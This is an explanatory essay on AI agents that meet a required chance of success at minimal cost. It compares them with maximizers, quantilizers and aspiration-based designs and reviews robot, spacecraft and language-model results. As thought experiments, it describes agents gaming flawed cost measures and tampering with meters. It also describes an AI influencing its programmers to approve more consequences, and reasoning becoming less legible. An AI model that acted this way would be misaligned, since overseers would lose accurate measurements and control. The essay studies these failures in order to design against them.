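The top two rows follow from theorems by Kwa and colleagues, and the last row follows from a single constructed example by Majka and El-Mhamdi. Plan F belongs in the last row because its large harm makes its error large.

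Kwa and colleagues also examined two models that score language models' answers, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about scores for text, but it provides little evidence about cost measures for agents that act in the world. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) warns that algorithms that can change their environment may create heavy tails themselves, for example when a recommendation system makes people addicted to what it recommends.

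### How far ordinary plans are from the floor

Whether minimizing cost leads to extreme behavior depends partly on how much further the agent could reduce the cost. In the post about widgets, an efficient factory is enough to make 15, but making 10,000 takes control of the whole industry. The post's general claim is that an AI gains more from controlling the world when the values it has to reach are more unusual. For Mickey's broom, a recorded cost of 2.9 would be normal, but 0.001 would be very unusual and might require unusual means.

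The size of the task matters for the same reason. Suppose building an aqueduct has a recorded cost of 400. The broom would never build one to fill a single cauldron, because carrying the water has a cost of only 3. But if it has to fill the cauldron every morning for a year, carrying water has a total cost of 1,095, and the aqueduct has the lower cost. Building it may be sensible, since people build aqueducts for the same reason, but the broom is now choosing among projects that can do much more damage if the measure leaves something out. A designer can reduce this danger by setting small tasks and picking a measure on which ordinary plans already score near the minimum.

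A critic can answer that a small saving may come with a large harm. The broom ignores any harm that its cost doesn't include, so it would choose a plan that ruins the garden if that plan saved 0.005.

But when the savings are small, a small penalty is enough to deter extreme behavior. If Mickey adds a penalty of slightly more than 3 for leaving the workshop or using a machine he didn't provide, no plan that does these things can beat C. He doesn't need to know what harm they would do. A success maximizer would accept any penalty to become slightly more certain of success. The weakness is that Mickey has to describe the suspicious behavior well enough that the broom can't avoid the penalty by doing something similar.

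Some cost measures have no lower bound. If cost means money spent minus money earned, a broom tasked with filling a cauldron has an incentive to become as rich as it can. Counting only the money it spends removes this incentive.

It also matters what the agent does when its cost is at the minimum. Kwa and colleagues consider a language model whose training rewards it for good answers, up to a cap, and penalizes it for departing from its original behavior. Once the reward is close to the cap, almost all the remaining gain comes from reducing the penalty, so optimization shifts to that term, as critics of cost minimization fear. This extreme is harmless, because a model with no penalty behaves exactly as it did before training, but the model is also no more useful than it was. A chance constraint would prevent that by requiring a high enough probability of success, but the smallest departure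 that meets the constraint could be harmful, like breaking the pipe.

### Changing the world or changing the meter

The broom can lower its recorded cost by doing less or by making the meter record less. Doing less reaches its limit fairly soon, because something still has to move the water. Tampering with the meter can lower the recorded cost much further. If disconnecting the meter has a recorded cost of 0.5, the broom can then do anything and the total stays at 0.5. Every acceptable plan, including the flood, then has the same recorded cost, as happens when an impact measure saturates.

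One defense is to put the meter where reaching it would cost more than 3, so that the broom gains nothing by tampering. Another is to define cost as the energy the broom predicts it will actually use, just as Mickey could define success by the cauldron rather than the camera.

These defenses have to cover every way the AI could manipulate its measured impact, including by influencing people. Arbital points out that an AI that plans across several tasks may have an incentive to influence its programmers so that they give it tasks with less impact. If the programmers can declare certain consequences acceptable, the AI may also steer them toward approving more consequences. Either kind of influence would lower its recorded impact without any tampering with equipment.

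A human accountant who wants to report low costs has the same two options. Most ways of hiding costs are too much trouble for a small saving, but a more skilled agent may find them easy. A designer therefore has to recheck how much effort tampering takes whenever the agent improves.

### How many plans the agent can consider

Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits a gap in the measure and appears to have a lower cost than every plan that doesn't. An agent that considers 10 plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 the agent is nearly certain to find one. An optimizer that can only adjust the five dimensions of a submarine hull may never find such a plan.

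Real agents don't consider every action. In MIRI's transcript of his talk, Soares calls the broom's method "sorta-argmax" because the broom has no time to evaluate every action and picks the best one it can find. If the cost measure includes the search itself, the agent has a reason to stop early. Suppose recorded costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and examining each plan costs 0.001. The agent's best policy is then to accept the first plan whose cost is at least 2.7 below average, which takes about 300 plans to find. Like Simon's house seller, the agent uses a threshold because continuing to search has a cost.

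A more capable agent can examine more plans for the same cost, so minimizing cost limits its search less. Arbital warns that greater capability also widens the range of plans that might exploit a flaw in the cost measure. Soares adds that a system with a modest overall goal may contain parts that optimize something else, such as memory use. A designer who has limited the main search may have missed these parts.

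Designers can narrow the search by narrowing the task. In the comments on *AGI is likely to be cautious*, one reader proposes dividing work into short, separate jobs and making each agent forget everything afterward. One such job might be finding the best layout for a given list of factory equipment. Another reader doubts that most valuable work can be divided this way, and expects developers to abandon the restriction if it makes their systems less capable. Running a company, for example, is probably harder to divide than filling a cauldron.

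### Whether the errors have a limit

Suppose the measure never understates the cost of any plan by more than B, and it records C accurately. The agent's chosen plan has a recorded cost of at most 3, because C was available. Therefore

intended cost of the chosen plan ≤ 3 + B

This holds no matter how many plans the agent considers or how well it searches. With B = 50, the limit is 53, and plan F comes close at 52. A success maximizer has no such limit, even with a perfect cost measure.

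B is hard to establish because it has to cover every acceptable plan the agent could find, including those nobody has thought of. If a locked door keeps the broom from affecting anything outside the workshop, and the workshop and its contents are worth 40, then uncounted damage can't exceed 40. But that limit comes mostly from the door, which would also limit the damage a success maximizer could do.

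Overstated costs also cause trouble. If an impact measure has no upper limit, a tiny chance of an enormous penalty can dominate the expected cost. Arbital describes a proposed impact penalty of the form X/Y, where Y could come very close to zero in some imaginable worlds. Yudkowsky objected to the denominator. Capping the penalty solves this problem. A one-in-a-billion chance of a penalty of a trillion adds 1,000 to the expected cost of plan C, but with a cap of 1,000 it adds only a millionth. The cap also makes every disaster above 1,000 count the same, but the broom would still avoid a plan that was likely to cause one.

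A designer could also use several measures at once. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining measures might weaken Goodhart's law, though they leave this to future work. Suppose Mickey has two measures, each of which misses one harmful plan in a thousand, and he counts whichever cost is higher. If their failures are independent, both miss a harmful plan only one time in a million, and the chance of finding a missed plan among 1,000 falls from 63% with one measure to about 0.1% with two. But the failures probably won't be independent, since people tend to forget the same things. For example, if both measures leave out the neighbor's garden, the broom still sends the stream through it.

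## What happens when learning systems are trained this way?

So far the broom has picked from a list of plans, but a robot or language model that learns has no such list. Its trainers start with a policy that does the task badly or wastefully and make thousands of small changes to it. To produce a success-constrained agent this way, they have to combine success and cost in one training signal and keep adjusting the balance between them.

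### The training loop

The usual method is primal-dual training, which adjusts the policy and a multiplier λ in turn. The multiplier is the price that the trainer currently puts on success. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy many times and estimate its success rate.
2. Raise λ if the rate is below the required probability p, and lower it if the rate is above p.
3. Change the policy in whatever direction increases λ × success − cost.

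The second step is the same kind of correction that Patil and colleagues made to their robot's penalty for failure:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (p − estimated success rate))

Suppose Mickey trains the broom with a step size of 10 and a required probability of 0.95, starting from λ = 0. With λ at 0, the broom does nothing and never succeeds, so λ rises to 9.5. The broom now chooses plan A, which succeeds with probability 0.80, so λ rises by 1.5 a round until it reaches 14. The broom then switches to plan C, which succeeds with exactly the required probability of 0.95, so λ stops changing.

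With a required probability of 0.90, the loop never settles. Once λ is near 13.3, the broom repeatedly follows plan A for one round and plan C for the next two. Its average probability of success is (0.80 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.90, the same mixture that the coin toss produced. But the trainer has to stop at some round, and stopping at one of the third of rounds that use plan A leaves the broom with a plan that doesn't meet the requirement. For a class of control problems, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) proves that its version of the loop converges to a single policy that is both optimal and acceptable.

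In practice, estimates of the success rate are also noisy. If the true rate is 0.95, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so λ keeps changing even when the policy is right.

When no policy can meet the requirement, λ rises without limit, which is one of the ways the broom ended up at plan E. A trainer can prevent this by capping λ. With a cap of 1,000, the broom stops at plan D even when the required probability is 0.99999. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that, for the problems it studies, trainers can search for the best multiplier within a fixed range, so a high enough cap does not exclude that multiplier.

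*CSPO* (2026) describes the loop as the standard approach to constrained learning and names PPO-Lagrangian, from 2019, as one of many algorithms built on it. (PPO is a widely used training algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.) An earlier method, constrained policy optimization, dates from 2017.

*Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the loop to a problem much like the broom's. A program must choose numerical solvers for a chemistry simulation so as to minimize computation while keeping the average excess error within an allowance. While the error is within tolerance, the reward is minus the amount of computation used, so greater accuracy earns no extra reward.

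### Why success is hard to learn from

To improve a policy, a trainer needs to know how a small change to it would affect the result. A single run rarely shows this, because success is all or nothing. If the broom tilts its bucket a little less, that usually doesn't change whether the cauldron ends up full.

The probability of success can still change smoothly, and a trainer can estimate its slope from many runs. Let S be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let π(aₜ | sₜ) be the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ. Then

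∇P(success) = E[S × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the policy's adjustable numbers. In practice, this means making the actions from successful runs more likely.

Training this way works poorly when each run is long. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained humanoid robots in simulated episodes of 10 seconds, with 50 decisions per second. Under the exact constraint, those 500 decisions produce a single 1 or 0 recording whether the run succeeded. Learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was so sparse. Requiring a high probability of success makes this worse, since 100 runs of a policy that succeeds 99% of the time contain only about one failure to learn from.

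Mestres and colleagues therefore switched to a surrogate, a quantity that is easier to learn from and stands in for the probability. They charge the robot for every unsafe step and limit the expected total. Leaving aside discounting, which loosens the guarantee slightly, the condition is

expected number of unsafe steps ≤ 1 − p

By Boole's inequality, a policy that meets this condition also meets the chance constraint. Training also adds a small penalty that grows as the robot nears the edge of the safe region, so the robot gets a signal before it fails. The drawback is that a long failure counts once for every step it lasts. If every failure lasts 50 steps and the allowance is 0.05, the robot may fail in at most one run in a thousand.

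Cordiano and colleagues avoid the double counting by adding a memory of past failures to the state. Only the first unsafe step in a run is counted, so the expected count is exactly the probability of failure. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) gets the same result by ending the run at the first failure and applying the penalty then.

Another surrogate measures how far each run misses the target instead of recording only whether it succeeds. Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulate 512 flights to Mars at a time and sort them from the smallest miss to the largest. With a required probability of 0.95, the 487th flight must arrive inside the target region, and the penalty grows with its distance outside. A slightly better policy can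 therefore get a slightly better score even if the same flights still fail.

### Robots and spacecraft

Cordiano and colleagues minimize cost under a joint chance constraint over an unlimited time horizon. Their iterative method converges to an optimal policy, which therefore uses its allowed probability of failure wherever that lowers the cost. They report that, in a numerical example, a learned approximation of this policy compared well in performance and computation with controllers that replan as they run.

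The Mars policy used almost none of its allowance for failure. An ordinary optimizer first planned a 349-day flight without accounting for uncertainty, and a neural network then learned corrections to that plan. The objective was to minimize the 95th percentile of the total velocity change, which determines how much fuel the mission has to carry. Chaudhary and colleagues chose fixed penalties for breaking the requirements instead of adjusting a multiplier.

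Under the policy, all 100,000 simulated flights arrived within Mars's gravitational sphere of influence, although the required probability was only 0.95. The 95th percentile of velocity change was 12.66 km/s, 5.5% below a published benchmark and 25.8% above the plan that ignored uncertainty. Arrival positions and speeds also varied only about half as much as the designers permitted. Given these margins, an optimizer that truly minimized velocity change could probably have found a plan that needed less of it.

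In the plane of Earth's orbit, the flights' average arrival point was about 108,000 km from the target, compared with about 400 km for the benchmark. Chaudhary and colleagues say they expected this, because the objective did not require a small average miss. The flights still met the designers' definition of success because the target region has a radius of 577,000 km. The recorded cost would not include any fuel needed later to correct the position.

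Mestres and colleagues reverse this arrangement by maximizing a task reward subject to a limit on unsafe behavior. Their humanoid learned to walk, to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 m, and to crawl with its base and head below 0.2 m. Ordinary PPO with the same task reward broke the height limits in squatting and crawling, while their method stayed within them. In squatting, their method was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, with very similar performance. The learned policies worked on a real humanoid and a small drone without further training, although some assumptions behind the safety proofs did not hold in these experiments.

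In one comparison, ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe squatting did about as well as the new method on both safety and performance, as long as the penalty was right. The theory of Lagrange multipliers would predict this. But the right penalty depended heavily on the task, and Mestres and colleagues saw no clear way to choose it in advance. For the drone, larger penalties made ordinary training unstable.

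### Language models that think for less time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often repeat or recheck work that was already right. Each step uses tokens, so token count is a natural quantity to minimize.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, set the problem up as a success-constrained agent would. Their method, PALU, minimizes the length of a response while requiring a success rate of at least 0.8 on each training question. Adjusting a multiplier smoothly would take too long for a language model, so they use a simpler rule:

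- If the model met the requirement on a question in the previous round, the trainer cuts its token budget for that question.
- If it did not, the trainer restores the full budget of 16,000 tokens.

The model tries each question eight times, and its budget shrinks only if it gets at least seven right. The budget shrinks by the gap between the longest correct answer and the median one. If the longest correct answer took 4,000 tokens and the median took 2,500, a budget of 4,000 falls to 2,500. A response that exceeds its budget is cut off, but the model gets no extra reward for finishing early.

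When the model can't reach 0.8, the fallback is to train it for success with the full budget. The same fallback led the broom to flood the workshop, but it is fairly harmless here because the most the model can do is write 16,000 tokens.

Gao and colleagues trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 12,000 math problems and compared PALU with other ways of shortening its reasoning. L1-Max and ShorterBetter include length in the training reward, while TokenSkip trains the model on shortened examples. The averages cover five benchmarks. The original model used the most tokens on one of them, the math competition AIME.

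| | Average tokens | Average accuracy | Tokens on AIME | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,280 | 48.6% | 16,590 | 28.5% |
| PALU | 3,537 | 56.2% | 7,132 | 40.0% |
| L1-Max | 3,215 | 48.5% | 4,093 | 21.7% |
| ShorterBetter | 2,211 | 41.1% | 4,617 | 22.9% |
| TokenSkip | 1,697 | 30.9% | 2,231 | 6.8% |

PALU cut tokens by 65% and raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, Minerva, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 24.2%. The required success probability of 0.8 applied only to training questions, and the model reached it on two of the five benchmarks. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from extra math practice, since the main comparison doesn't include a model given the same training without the shrinking budget.

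L1-Max lost 6.8 percentage points on AIME, but its overall accuracy barely changed because small gains on three other benchmarks made up for the loss. It also cut tokens on AIME by 75%, compared with 57% for PALU. A designer who required an average accuracy of 48% would have accepted this model. PALU's requirement applies to each question separately, which gives the hard ones some protection.

In the first phase of training, accuracy rose as responses got shorter, which suggests that the model was dropping useless text. In the second phase, further shortening lowered accuracy. An agent that minimizes cost will keep shortening its responses in the second phase until its probability of success falls to the required minimum.

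*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that too heavy a penalty on length may make the model collapse into very short, wrong answers. One remedy, described in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), is to adjust the penalty during training according to the model's current accuracy.

NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes earlier accuracy losses to poor training technique rather than to the length penalty itself. It uses the simplest penalty, cutting off long responses. With better training technique, it shortened responses by more than 70% and still exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods. Some of the accuracy losses in the table above may therefore be avoidable.

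The shorter text may also be harder to follow. *Leash* (2025) adjusts a length penalty with a multiplier and cuts tokens by about 60% on average with no loss of accuracy. The models mostly dropped redundant summaries and self-reflection, and kept what *Leash* calls the essential structure. But a person checking the reasoning might have relied on those summaries, which a token count includes only as extra length. These results report accuracy and length, neither of which measures whether the reasoning became less legible.

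These results don't show a model moving its work outside the token count, and a model answering a math question in text has few ways to do that. The people measuring computation have more ways to leave work out. Tokens per answer exclude the roughly 1,100 GPU hours used in PALU's main training run. They also don't reflect how many answers the model writes. *DLER* reports that its model can write several short answers in parallel with higher accuracy and less delay than the original, but eight answers of 1,500 tokens each would use 12,000 tokens, more than one long answer of 10,000.

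### Choosing the cheapest model

A company can also save money by sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. A cascade tries the small model first and calls the large one only if the first answer seems unreliable. FrugalGPT and RouteLLM are earlier systems that combine or choose models in this way.

Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, minimizes the expected cost of a two-model cascade subject to a required accuracy. The task was to pick out details such as the camera, lens and aperture from 75,000 photo searches. The method has three steps:

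1. Measure how close the small model came to choosing a different token at each point in its answer.
2. Use past results to convert this uncertainty into a probability of error.
3. Send a query to the large model if that probability exceeds a threshold, and set the threshold to give the lowest cost that meets the required accuracy.

Kotte measured accuracy with F1, a score that penalizes both missed details and wrong ones. The required score was 0.91.

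| | F1 | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0.847 | 1.00 |
| Cascade | 0.91 | 2.08 |
| Large model only | 0.932 | 3.02 |

The cascade met its requirement at a recorded cost 31% below that of the large model. Most of the accuracy it lost was on cameras and lenses, which the small model handled worst. The requirement applied only to the overall score, so the cascade could meet it despite these losses, much as the broom gave up on frozen mornings.

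The recorded cost also appears to omit the small model's run on queries that go to the large model. The router judges the small model's finished answer, so the small model has to run on every query, but the cost formula counts only the large model's 3.02 for those queries. A total of 2.08 means that about 53% of queries went to the large model. Counting both models gives 1 + 0.535 × 3.02, or about 2.6, which reduces the saving from 31% to about 13%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) includes the cost of every model that the cascade calls.

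A router can avoid most of this expense by predicting failure before the small model writes anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a simple probe on a model's internal activity to estimate whether it will answer correctly. In one test, a cascade built on this probe matched the stronger model's accuracy of 91.2% at 17% lower cost. In another, on the GSM8K math benchmark, a router used the probe to choose among five options and reached 94.1% accuracy for $0.43. A router with perfect foresight would have reached 97.8% for slightly less, so better prediction could improve accuracy without raising the cost.

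The success rate of a cascade that checks finished answers depends on how accurate its checker is. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) considers two models that are each right half the time, independently of each other. Choosing between them at random gives a success rate of 0.5. Using the second model whenever a perfect checker rejects the first model's answer raises this to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

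By the same reasoning, an agent with a perfect checker and a 0.5 chance of success on each independent attempt must be allowed five attempts to meet a required probability of 0.95. It makes only about 1.9 attempts on average because it stops at the first success. If the checker also accepts half of the wrong answers, each attempt gives an accepted right answer with probability 0.5 and an accepted wrong one with probability 0.25. The agent's probability of success then can't exceed 0.5 / 0.75, or two-thirds, however many attempts it makes. But if the designer counts every accepted answer as a success, the agent appears to exceed 0.95 with three attempts.

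*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) penalizes cost instead of requiring a success rate. It finds the best thresholds for many different penalty weights, tracing out the best available combinations of cost and accuracy.

### Thresholds on everything except the goal

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents SITAlign, a method that reverses the success-constrained design by maximizing one quality of a language model's response, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. The method is based on Simon's idea that people accept "good enough" on some criteria.

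SITAlign guides a model's choice of tokens as it writes, without retraining it. For each next token, the method considers ten candidates and estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished response would be with each one. It favors the candidates with the highest combined score, using multipliers that it recalculates at every token. Each multiplier corresponds to a threshold and is zero if the response would meet that threshold anyway.

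Chehade and colleagues used a program that scores harmlessness from −36 to 0. They set the threshold at −12 because GPT-4 classified more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher as harmless. The threshold applies to the expected score rather than to the probability of a harmless response, so it is not quite a chance constraint.

One experiment compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of all the qualities. GPT-4 judged whether each method's responses were at least as good as a baseline model's. SITAlign beat the weighted sum by 22.3% on helpfulness and met the requirement that half its responses be at least as harmless as the baseline's. The weighted sum scored higher on harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's harmlessness threshold made its responses less helpful and slightly more harmless, until harmlessness leveled off.

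*LACONIC* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for reasoning models, maximizing reward while keeping the average number of tokens within a budget. Because the budget applies to the average, the model can use more tokens on hard problems and fewer on easy ones.

Because these designs still optimize something, SITAlign will tend to favor responses that exploit flaws in the helpfulness score, just as a success-constrained agent favors plans that exploit flaws in the cost. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether its approach reduces this kind of over-optimization.

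None of the results above compares a success-constrained agent with a success maximizer on side effects or on the resources it acquires. The robot experiments count only violations of limits that the designers had written into the training. The language models could do little but write text, so they had no opportunity to cause side effects such as diverting a stream. The harvest game would allow such a comparison. One agent could maximize its chance of bringing in the crop, and another could minimize fuel with a required success probability of 0.95. Neither would have instructions about animals, and the researchers could count how many animals each agent drove over and measure how much fuel it took.

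## Can the cost be bounded instead of minimized?

Mickey wants a full cauldron for a reasonable amount of trouble and doesn't need the lowest possible cost. The broom prefers plan F to plan C only because F's recorded cost is 1 unit lower. Several designs keep the required probability of success but don't minimize cost, and they differ in how they choose among the plans still allowed.

### A ceiling on cost

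The simplest replacement for minimizing cost is a second threshold, so that the agent accepts any plan whose probability of success is at least p and whose cost is at most a ceiling. With p = 0.95 and a ceiling of 20, the broom may take C, D or F. It can't take E, which the threshold satisficer could, and it has no reason to prefer F to C. If the neighbor blocks every plan except E, the broom gives up, whereas the success-constrained broom would flood the workshop.

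Bounding the cost gives a weaker worst-case guarantee than minimizing it. If the measure never understates a cost by more than B, the intended cost is at most 20 + B with the bound, compared with 3 + B for the minimizer. The advantage of the bound is that the broom no longer seeks out the plans whose cost the measure understates most.

The ceiling can be too high or too low. A ceiling of 1,000 allows E again. A very low ceiling can do worse than leave the task undone. With a ceiling of 2.5, C and D no longer qualify but F still does, so the broom is certain to divert the stream. A designer should therefore set the ceiling well above what the task normally costs.

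A ceiling on expected cost also lets the broom occasionally follow a high-cost plan if it may choose at random. It could follow C on 993 mornings in 1,000 and E on the other seven, for an average cost of 9.98. Mickey can rule out this mix by adding another chance constraint, such as a probability of at most 0.001 that the cost exceeds 20.

Some proposals put an upper limit on success instead. In the comments on Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one reader describes an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Armstrong later described a "doubly bounded satisficer" in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, though he says it isn't directly useful for anything. If the broom's probability of success has to lie between 0.95 and 0.98, the broom can choose only C or F. But if the neighbor has already filled the cauldron,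 success is almost certain, and the broom would have to put the water at risk to bring the probability back under 0.98, which an upper limit on cost doesn't require.

### Searching from the easy end

According to a comment on *Defining a limited satisficer*, a satisficer needs a way to score solutions, an order in which to consider them, and a threshold. The comment calls a satisficer well-behaved if it starts with solutions that take little effort and have few side effects, and moves toward those with a lot of both. To adjust the light in a room, such an agent would consider moving the curtains very early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never reach that option.

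If the search tries plans in exact order of cost, the first adequate plan is also the lowest-cost one, so the search is another way to solve the success-constrained problem. On the menu, the search reaches F before C. The comment suggests that plans should be ordered only roughly by effort, because sorting them all exactly would lose the simplicity that makes satisficing useful.

Sorting plans roughly by cost also helps with F. Suppose the broom sorts plans into those that cost up to 5, those that cost up to 50 and the rest, and goes through each group in random order. Half the time, it then finds C first. If the first group held 99 sound, adequate plans along with F, the broom would choose F only 1% of the time, while a minimizer would still choose F if F had the lowest recorded cost.

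The search also needs a stopping rule, because if the neighbor blocks everything in the first two groups, the broom moves on to the third and finds E. Another comment on the post suggests searching only while continuing takes little effort, or for a fixed number of steps. It adds that all these agents run an optimization with a different stopping rule, so they may share some of the drawbacks of optimizers.

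Another objection is that the order assumes doing harm takes effort. If "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" take about the same effort, the agent may adopt whichever comes up first. Armstrong accepts this and says it is why he wants to penalize the second kind of plan directly.

To recognize such plans, he imagines many other agents, each maximizing a different goal, and asks how much they would care about this agent. A good limited satisficer should make little difference to what most of them can achieve, and they should gain little by changing its goal or trading with it. An agent that cares only about gardens would be indifferent to plan C but would badly want to stop plan F. So F fails this test even if Mickey's cost measure leaves out the garden, as long as somebody thinks to imagine such an agent.

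Armstrong presents these conditions as something to aim for, and his post doesn't contain an algorithm that meets them.

### Drawing from plans people already use

The broom could also choose at random among the adequate plans, weighting each by how often a trusted group, such as human apprentices, uses it. If apprentices use a given plan with frequency π₀(plan), and use some adequate plan a fraction m of the time, the broom chooses each adequate plan with probability π₀(plan) / m.

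Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is closely related. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A q-quantilizer ranks plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the trusted distribution, and draws from that. It never chooses a plan more than 1/q times as often as the trusted group does. If harm is never negative, this limits the expected harm:

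E[harm] = Σ Q(plan) × harm(plan) ≤ Σ [π₀(plan) / q] × harm(plan) = E₀[harm] / q

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution and E₀ is the average for the trusted group. Nobody has to know which plans are harmful. The restricted draw has the same bound with m in place of q.

The table assumes a distribution for the apprentices and ranks plans by probability of success.

| Plan | Apprentices | Adequate plans only | Top 10% | Top 1% |
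|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, A or B | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 24% | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| F | 0.9% | 3% | 9% | 0 |
| D | 5% | 16.7% | 50% | 90% |
| E | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |
| Average intended cost | 3.6 | 9.0 | 20.9 | 109 |

The minimizer always chooses F, which has an intended cost of 52, so drawing from the adequate plans is much better on average. Adding a cost ceiling of 20 rules out E and lowers the average further, to 5.6. The 1% quantilizer floods the workshop on one morning in ten, a hundred times as often as the apprentices do, which is the most its bound permits.

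A quantilizer limits how much expected harm can rise but doesn't guarantee a probability of success, whereas the restricted draw fixes that probability, however much expected harm rises as a result. Here apprentices use an adequate plan 30% of the time, so expected harm can rise by a factor of at most about 3.3. If they did so only once in a million times, it could rise by a factor of a million, and the broom might break the pipe that clumsy apprentices sometimes break.

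The bound also depends on the broom drawing a whole plan at once. If it makes ten separate draws during a task, each with q = 0.3, it could choose a particular harmful sequence about 170,000 times as often as the apprentices do.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely safe. Optimizing as hard as possible, by contrast, might mean choosing among only bad apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Apprentices are a reasonable source for filling cauldrons, but a task that nobody has done has no such source.

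*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is worth having. If the agent's score leaves out only bad things, as Mickey's cost measure does, quantilizing gives the best worst-case guarantee. If the score can also leave out good things without limit, quantilizing gives a worse guarantee than simply copying the demonstrations or optimizing. Carey also proves that there is no limit on how badly an agent can perform if it has any chance of choosing an action that never appears in the demonstrations. A success-constrained agent can easily choose such an action, because the plan with the lowest cost may be one that no person has tried.

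Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay upright and move ahead.

| Task | How the optimizer exploited the score | Quantilizers compared with copying people |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better when very selective, otherwise similar |
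| Car between two hills | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Pinball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the optimizer on all three tasks. On at least the last two, copying people did better than both. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, so quantilizing should have done best there.

A quantilizer is harder to build for tasks where adequate plans are rare. Someone who can sample from the trusted distribution can draw plans until one passes, which takes about three tries for the apprentices but about a million if only one plan in a million is adequate. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training one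 an open problem.

### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that designs agents with no quantity to maximize. A person gives the agent an aspiration, a range of acceptable results. A system that manages the climate, for example, might have to hold warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Many policies can usually meet the range, and the agent chooses a safer one.

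The basic algorithm, in *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, aims for a single expected total:

1. For every state and action, calculate the lowest and highest expected total the agent could still reach.
2. Give each action its own target, which is the current target or the closest value that the action allows.
3. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and another whose target is no lower.
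4. Choose between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the current target.
5. After acting, put the new target at the same relative position within the range that is now achievable.

Suppose a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. Apples come in packs of three, and it can buy one pack or two. If it walks to the market, it always arrives, so it can expect between 3 and 6 apples. If it takes the bus, it arrives in time with probability 2/3, so it can expect between 2 and 4. If it considers staying home or walking, it averages 2.5 apples by walking with probability 5/6 and buying one pack, and otherwise staying home.

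If it considers the bus instead, the target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. When it reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, so it buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. Since it arrives only two-thirds of the time, the average is again 2.5.

An agent can hit a target average and still be unsafe. In the post's example, an agent could reach the right expected temperature by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Likewise, a broom with a target success probability of exactly 0.97 can mix C and D equally, or it can mix C and E and flood the workshop on 40% of mornings. How often the workshop floods depends on which two actions the broom picks in step 3.

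*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. Mickey could ask for a full cauldron with probability at least 0.95, a wet floor with probability at most 0.01, and an expected cost of at most 20. The achievable results form a many-sided shape that is hard to compute, so the planner uses a simpler shape inside it (a triangle when there are two quantities), whose corners are the results of a few reference policies.

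At each step, the planner picks one action freely and a few others that can counteract it. It shifts and shrinks the aspiration to fit each action, then gives the freely chosen action as much probability as it can while keeping the average acceptable. If the model of the world is right and no state repeats, the expected results will fall within the aspiration.

The free choice is where safety criteria come in. One criterion is how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried or malfunctioned, and another is how far the agent departs from a default policy. An obvious objection is that these criteria become a new objective, which the agent will push to an extreme. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing them for this reason. They suggest choosing each action with probability proportional to

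exp(−β × danger score)

where a larger β favors the lower scores more strongly. Suppose recorded cost serves as the danger score for C, D, E and F. With β = 0.1, the broom takes F 42% of the time and C 38%. With β = 0.5, it takes F 62% of the time, and as β grows it approaches the minimizer, which always takes F. With β = 0, all four are equally likely, including the flood. The objection therefore never quite goes away, though the designer can choose how much it matters.

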